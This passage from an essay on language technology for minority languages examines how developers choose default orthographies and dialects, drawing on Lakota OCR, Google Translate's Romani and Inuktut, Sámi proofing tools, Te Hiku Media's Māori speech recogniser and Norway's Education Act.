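Supporting B also requires text in B, and a small language may not have much. Wu and Bodhwani describe the same problem with surveys, where dividing people into smaller groups can reveal real differences but leaves fewer answers from each group. A developer with 1,000 pages in A and 400 in B has to decide whether to train one model or two.

Wright, Ma and colleagues (2026) compared these options for Lakota in *Design Considerations in Low-Resource Archival OCR*. Lakota has about 2,000 speakers, mainly in North and South Dakota, and more than ten orthographies. To train models that turn scanned pages into text, the researchers had 44 transcribed pages, 30 by the Lakota linguist Ella Deloria from the 1930s and 14 from later teaching materials in a different orthography. They trained separate models for the two sets and a joint model for both.

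The joint model looks much better than the separate models on whole pages, which also include a lot of English. When trained to correct first drafts that the same model had produced before this training, it got 3.8 percent of characters wrong, compared with 6.3 and 7.7 percent for the separate models. But the paper gives the same figure for the joint model on both sets of pages, so it is probably an average over all 44 pages, and the comparison may not be fair. The joint model's results are less favourable on the Lakota text alone.

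| Characters wrong, Lakota text only | Separate models | Joint model |
|---|---|---|
| Deloria's pages, read directly | 5.39% | 5.44% |
| Deloria's pages, correcting a first draft | 5.14% | 5.66% |
| Teaching materials, read directly | 3.75% | 3.48% |
| Teaching materials, correcting a first draft | 3.60% | 5.22% |

The joint model did better in only one of the four comparisons. Three of the gaps are about half a percentage point or less, and the fourth, larger gap comes from the smaller set of pages. The study therefore suggests that mixing orthographies often does little harm to a model's Lakota, which matters to a team that can maintain only one model. It doesn't show that mixing improves the model's Lakota.

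It also offers some hope for rarer orthographies, because the models needed little training data. Training on about 35 pages cut the error rate from 17.1 to 3.9 percent, and training on nine pages gave an error rate only 1.1 points higher.

Writing notices is harder than reading scanned pages, however, because no page shows the model which orthography to use, so someone has to specify it. A joint model for writing should therefore learn from texts labelled A or B, so that users can ask for either. Without labels, it would learn mainly that A is more common. If the developers normalise the text first, as several Kurdish projects did, it won't learn B at all.

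### The case against offering options

Choosing among options takes time and attention, and a teacher who needs a notice by Friday doesn't want to pick from ten orthographies with unfamiliar names. A program could instead ask once, showing the same sentence in each of the common orthographies so that the teacher only has to recognise the right one. It could also follow the spelling of the teacher's earlier notices.

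Guessing a person's preferred spelling from their name or location would be a mistake. Touo has rival church orthographies, so a program that guessed a user's spelling would in effect be guessing their religion.

Many people will also never change a setting, so whoever chooses the default has a lot of power. Suppose the chatbot starts with A and only a third of the B schools switch. Then 10 percent of notices are in B instead of 30 percent, and two thirds of the B schools send out notices in an orthography they don't use.

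Even so, a setting that few people use can greatly affect whether B survives. In the earlier model of a shrinking spelling, software wrote 30 percent of all text and always used A, and 5 percent of human writers always used B. B eventually fell to about 10 percent of the text. If users get the software to write a tenth of its text in B, B settles at about 19 percent instead. The numbers are invented, but the example shows why low use is a weak reason to leave the setting out.

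A more serious worry is that supporting every form could weaken a common standard that a small community has only just managed to agree on. Kven writers needed a standard they could show to teachers who called their language wrong, and learners may find a standard with fewer options easier. If every child's app writes Kven differently, the schoolbooks become somewhat less useful as a model. Large languages can cope with this variety more easily because they have plenty of books and teachers.

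This objection is stronger for some kinds of text than for others. A first reader for six-year-olds should probably keep to one orthography, and if the community has agreed on one, a chatbot that helps write the book should use it. A letter to a grandmother doesn't need to follow the schoolbook, and correcting it won't help the standard much. The school notice is somewhere in between, so it is reasonable to let the school choose. Even if a program writes A by default, its spellchecker can accept B wherever a user types it.

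Some Lakota speakers already treat their best-known standard, the Standard Lakota Orthography, as a suggestion. Many community members object to having one standard for a language that people speak in different ways. They also object that the outside organisation behind it sought copyrights over cultural materials. According to Wright and colleagues, the Standing Rock community adopted it anyway because its systematic spelling is easier to use in teaching. People there call it the "suggested" orthography.

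## Who should choose the default, and by what procedure?

Even when a program offers two orthographies, someone has to decide which comes first. In 2024 Google made such choices for Romani and Inuktut, using a different procedure for each.

### Romani in June, Inuktut in October

On 27 June 2024 Google announced 110 new languages for its translation app, including Romani, which has many dialects across Europe. Caswell (2024), in *110 new languages are coming to Google Translate*, explained that many languages have no standard form, so there is no "right" variety to pick. Google therefore prioritizes the most commonly used one. Its Romani is closest to Southern Vlax, a dialect common online, but includes elements of Northern Vlax and Balkan Romani.

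The company was open about this, but the result doesn't quite follow its own rule. A blend of three dialects is probably not the most common variety anywhere. A dialect can also be common online because its speakers have better internet access, even if it isn't the most widely spoken.

The Spanish Roma organisation FSG welcomed the launch in *Google Translate includes the Romani language in its latest expansion* (2024), although it found mistakes in everyday words in its first test. *Google Translate's Latest Update Is Reshaping The World* (Nauendorff, 2024) reports that a European network of Roma organisations was also pleased, but that many communities had no time to give an opinion. Some people regard Romani as a closed language that outsiders shouldn't learn, though Nauendorff doesn't say how many.

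Inuktut followed in October. According to Cabin Radio's *How Google Translate learned Inuktut*, Caswell and a colleague first built a basic model that wrote in syllabics, then asked ITK, the national Inuit organisation, how good the model's translations were. ITK also told them about the Roman orthography, and Google worked with ITK to adapt an existing converter so the app could offer both scripts. Caswell told Williams in *Google Translate adds Inuktut language to its online service* that ITK also helped decide whether the model made too many mistakes to release.

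The translator Suzie Napayok-Short entered "legally, my hands are tied" into the translation tool and got a sentence about hands tied with rope, but she was still impressed. Another translator, Jeannie Nayoumealuk, entered her name and home village in Nunavik. Nunatsiaq News' *‘My name is Jeannie and I am from Inukjuak’* (2024) reports that she got a sentence any Inuk could understand, but in another region's dialect. A reader who commented on Williams's article found words from several regions in the translations and warned that if Inuit couldn't agree on common rules, such tools would decide for them.

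ITK's advice settled the question of script but not of dialect. One reason may be that ITK joined after the basic model existed. A converter can add a script at that stage, but a dialect needs its own texts. Earlier consultation might not have helped much. Caswell said Google lacked enough text for a working model of Ojibway or Cree, and a single Inuktut dialect could have the same problem. An ITK adviser hoped that users would one day be able to choose a dialect.

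It is also much easier to see whom Google should ask about Inuktut than about Romani, whose speakers live all over Europe.

### Going by the most frequent form

Following usage takes a developer almost no work, because a model does it anyway. It favours whoever has put the most text online, but it may be good enough if one form clearly dominates and everyone can read it.

It doesn't always favour the powerful. The same launch included N'ko, the Manding alphabet that spread without state support. Caswell mentions the active research community that develops technology for N'ko. A developer who had asked West African governments which spelling to use might have left it out.

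The procedure fails when the available text comes from a few prolific writers or from earlier software. It also fails when no variety dominates, as the Romani mixture suggests.

### Deferring to a norm body

A norm body can identify contested forms for a developer, which no frequency count can do. But deferring to the body favours the people whose forms it has accepted. Consulting it takes the developer a few meetings but may take the body a lot of work. Norway's language council, Språkrådet, has the equivalent of 35 full-time staff, and its *Årsrapport 2025* describes testing software as a heavy use of its resources. A committee of volunteers could hardly do such testing.

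Even a developer willing to follow a language body can find that it hasn't ruled. The developers of a spellchecker for North Sámi, the largest of the Sámi languages of northern Europe, had to ask the Sámi language board about a long list of such cases. The list, in GiellaLT's *Finite state and Constraint Grammar based analysers, proofing tools and other resources*, dates from around the time of a board meeting in October 2005. Many of the questions concerned differences between eastern and western dialects. One conditional verb form, for example, was *manašit* in the east and *manalit* in the west. In other cases the board had decided long ago, but nobody enforced the decision and writers did as they liked.

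In March 2006 the board's administration referred the developers to existing dictionaries, term lists and decisions. The developers took this to include a grammar by Klaus Peter Nickel, which mostly gave the western forms on one question about vowels. So where the board had no answer, what the spellchecker accepted could depend on a grammarian's examples. GiellaLT records that the grammars were too imprecise for one problem in Lule Sámi, a smaller language, and that the developers instead used a system devised for translating the Bible.

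### Letting users choose

Letting people choose favours those who know what the options mean, and it doesn't help those who don't know that a rule is in dispute. The developer also has to build and test each option.

The first grammar checker for Lule Sámi, released in 2023, lets users switch off any type of correction. Mikkelsen and Wiechetek (2023), in *Supporting Language Users*, were unsure how people would receive the checker's rules for the verb "to be". The rules come from a 1989 grammar, but many texts don't follow them, and the translators of the New Testament took another approach. A confident writer who agrees with the translators can turn the rules off, but then also loses help with genuine mistakes with that verb. A learner will probably leave them on.

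### Communities that build their own tools

Lule Sámi has between 800 and 3,000 speakers, and few older speakers write it easily. Mikkelsen, who belongs to the community, and Wiechetek work with Divvun, a group that the Norwegian Sámi Parliament and government founded in 2004. Under an agreement, whatever Divvun develops belongs to the Sámi people through that parliament.

Ownership didn't settle who had the authority to set the norm. Mikkelsen and Wiechetek write that they have no such authority but may now have the strongest influence on how people build sentences in Lule Sámi. They thought speakers couldn't wait for every question to be settled, so they released six of their 18 types of rule, mainly those that worked best, and presented their choices to the community at the launch. In a test, 96 percent of the corrections to the verb "to be" agreed with texts the team had marked up. This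 result can't show whether speakers accept the rules.

Te Hiku Media, the Māori broadcaster that trained its own speech recogniser, gave its language specialists the power to stop a release. In the Far North of New Zealand, many native speakers pronounce the *wh* in words such as *whakarongo* ("to listen") as *h*, but the accepted spelling keeps *wh*. *Solving Failure Modes in the Creation of Trustworthy Language Technologies* (Leoni, Steven and colleagues, 2024) describes a new version of the recogniser that had a lower word error rate than the old one but sometimes got this spelling wrong, turning *whakamua* ("forward") into *haka mua*, which makes no sense.

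The team held the new version back because Te Hiku answers to five Far North tribes. The team suspected that 930 hours of added English recordings had strengthened the link between the sound and the letter *h*. Adding about 90 hours of varied Māori speech and more than 500 hours of artificial recordings that switched between languages fixed the problem and lowered the error rate further. The team was less strict about another fault, a confusion between *ko* and *kua*, because either word could be grammatical there.

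A company that looked only at the average would probably have released the worse version. But this procedure favours the groups the builder answers to. Te Hiku's recordings include speakers from other regions, but those speakers have less influence over its decisions. Community builders also choose norms. According to the ITU, the United Nations telecommunications agency, Te Hiku's pronunciation app aims to "restore the native sound of the language" and keep out English influence. By that standard, someone who grew up with English and speaks Māori with an English accent should be corrected.

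Eleven people worked on Te Hiku's data science project. Indigenous Business Review's *Teaching the machines to speak* reports that the New Zealand government funds Te Hiku's seven-year programme to help smaller communities build similar tools. Older methods based on written rules need fewer resources. In *The GiellaLT infrastructure*, Moshagen, Pirinen and colleagues (2023) estimate that a keyboard takes about a month of work, and that a good model of a language's word forms, the basis of a spellchecker, takes at least a year. Both estimates are for communities that use GiellaLT's shared software, which supports 130 languages, including Inari Sámi, which has 450 speakers and its own spellchecker.

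Their system keeps forms outside the norm but labels them. The spellchecker leaves these forms out, while a program that analyses real texts can still recognise them. If the norm changes, the developers can change the labels instead of collecting the words again.

They also mostly translate out of minority languages into majority ones, although people have asked for the reverse. Bad machine translation could harm Sámi in a way that it does not harm Norwegian. The choice is cautious, but it leaves speakers without something they want.

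Even a community that owns its software may depend on a larger company to display it. Moshagen and colleagues report that Microsoft Word didn't let them underline grammatical errors in the text, so their North Sámi corrections appeared in a sidebar.

### When the procedures conflict

No single procedure works everywhere, but procedures can be combined. The person or institution responsible for a text should choose its form if the software allows it. A norm body that people follow should set the default, and the most frequent form should be used only when there is nobody suitable to ask. Community ownership is valuable mainly because it lets speakers reverse any of these decisions.

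When rival bodies disagree about a language's norms, that is a reason to have no default. A chatbot for Touo could ask each user to pick an orthography before it writes anything. If the developer can support only one orthography, it should consult both churches before building anything and be prepared to drop the project.

Where many speakers reject the official body, a developer who follows it takes its side, as Microsoft found with the Mapuche alphabet. A developer can look at what people write when nobody requires the official form. If they mostly avoid that form, it still belongs in the menu and in official documents, but it is a poor default for private messages.

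When a language is spoken in several countries, its speakers may need different defaults for a while. Divvun's *Evaluation of an FST-based spellchecker for North Saami* recounts that North Sámi had one orthography in Finland and another in Norway and Sweden until a common one replaced both in 1978. Eastern and western dialects still differed after the reform. Developers can also limit country-specific versions to the parts of a tool where habits differ. Moshagen and colleagues provide separate South Sámi computer keyboards for Norway and Sweden, but the same phone keyboard for both.

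A smaller group within a minority-language community needs more protection than being counted in an average. Te Hiku's treatment of *wh* suggests a rule that other developers could copy: test each known dialect separately, and don't release a version that breaks one. The test can be small, as Te Hiku used 60 minutes of audio to examine a different fault. But someone has to know that the dialect exists and what its speakers would find unacceptable.

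None of this helps Roma who want their language closed to outsiders, because they object to the tool itself. Translating only out of the language, which is safer for Sámi, would be worse for them because it would help outsiders understand Romani. Other Roma organisations welcomed the tool, which doesn't resolve this objection but does show that leaving Romani out would have disappointed people too.

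### The duty in Norway's Education Act

All these procedures depend on the developer's goodwill unless somebody can apply pressure. Norway has tried to apply it through its schools. Since August 2024, section 15-4 of the Education Act has required schools to use writing software that supports both Bokmål and Nynorsk and follows the official spelling. The government had proposed adding "as far as possible", but the final Act doesn't contain those words. Noregs Mållag (2023), which campaigns for Nynorsk, had wanted them removed, though it conceded that few products would then qualify.

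Under Språkrådet's strict reading of the duty, a program must find every error, accept every permitted form, however rare, and work equally well in both standards. None of the seven programs it tested in March 2026 met all these requirements. The duty falls on schools, so a school can break the law by using the same software as nearly every other school, while the supplier breaks no rule.

School dictionaries need the council's approval, and most of those in use have it. Software for writing needs no approval, and according to the council's annual report, the ministries concerned have proposed no remedy for its poor quality. The council now asks whether software should need approval too. Requiring approval would put more pressure on suppliers, but if every program failed, the ministries would have to take software away from pupils or grant exceptions.

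A staged requirement seems more practical. The best programs missed about a third of the errors, so no program will meet a demand for perfection for some time. But three of the seven marked nothing in the error-free Nynorsk text, and a fourth marked nothing in the error-free Bokmål text. The government could start by refusing programs that mark permitted forms as errors. It could also set a modest minimum for finding real errors, so that a checker that never marks anything wouldn't pass.

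The Act also has a gap for Sámi writing software. Teaching materials in Sámi must follow official spelling, according to *§ 15-3 Krav til rettskriving og krav til skriftspråk i læremiddel*, guidance from Norway's education directorate (Udir), but the rule on writing software mentions only Bokmål and Nynorsk.

### Proposals based on rights and ordinary usage

Europe's two main treaties on minority languages and national minorities date from the 1990s. Birnie (2025), in *No language left behind?*, points out that they predate the rise of the internet and deal mostly with radio and television. Human rights law and AI regulation cover other parts of the problem but are supervised separately. Birnie calls for a framework or body to bring all these rules together.

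A right to digital tools would help most with languages that have none, but it is less clear how it would settle a dispute within a language. It could push communities into negotiating a common spelling, as one of these treaties did in Cornwall. Some communities might welcome that, while others could end up with a standard they weren't ready for. A good framework would therefore fund tools for more than one orthography.

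The *Cagliari Statement on Linguistic and Conceptual Justice in AI* (Çimendereli, Contesi and Mizumoto, 2026) objects to models that learn mainly from English and then treat English usage as a guide to other languages. The statement, which began collecting signatures in autumn 2026, calls for alignment in each language to be based on how ordinary speakers use their words.

In a comment on the announcement, an AI agent called Aheng objected that if usage means what most speakers do, the majority within each language gains the authority that English had. Contesi replied that usage needn't mean the majority's usage, because speakers differ in expertise, and that languages deserve more respect than one user's peculiar habits. The first point is fair, but it leaves open who counts as an expert. The second doesn't cover dialects, because a form that a whole region uses isn't a personal habit.

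### What a developer can write down

A developer with no money for any of this can still document the default. Google explained its Romani in a few sentences, and within four days FSG had reprinted the explanation for its readers alongside news of the launch. People who might have taken the output for standard Romani could learn that it was a mixture.

A useful note would give the form chosen, the reason, the people consulted and a way to object. For the language with orthographies A and B, it might read: "This program writes A unless you choose B. We chose A because 70 percent of schools use it. The teachers' association agreed, but the writers' union did not. The spellchecker accepts both. Write to us at this address if you disagree. We will review the choice in January." A developer who consulted nobody should admit it in the note.

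Such a note also helps meet Raz's condition that people must be able to know whether an authority is legitimate. A teacher who reads it can tell a disputed rule from a settled one, though it doesn't make the default fair. The note belongs where users choose the language, since few of them will read a technical paper.

Other developers need more detail. A team that normalises its text should publish the table of replacements and, where the licence allows, the original text. The team should also state how finished its tool is. GiellaLT's *Spellcheckers and Proofing Tools* sorts its spellcheckers into experimental, alpha, beta and production versions, so a school knows not to rely on an early one.

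The process for objecting is the part most likely to exist formally but not work in practice. Google lets users report bad translations, which suits complaints like the one from a reader of Williams's article, who got only one of several Inuktut words for "sister". It is much less suited to a complaint that the whole app uses the wrong dialect. That complaint has to reach someone who can change the default, and the developer should publish the answer so that others with the same complaint can find it.
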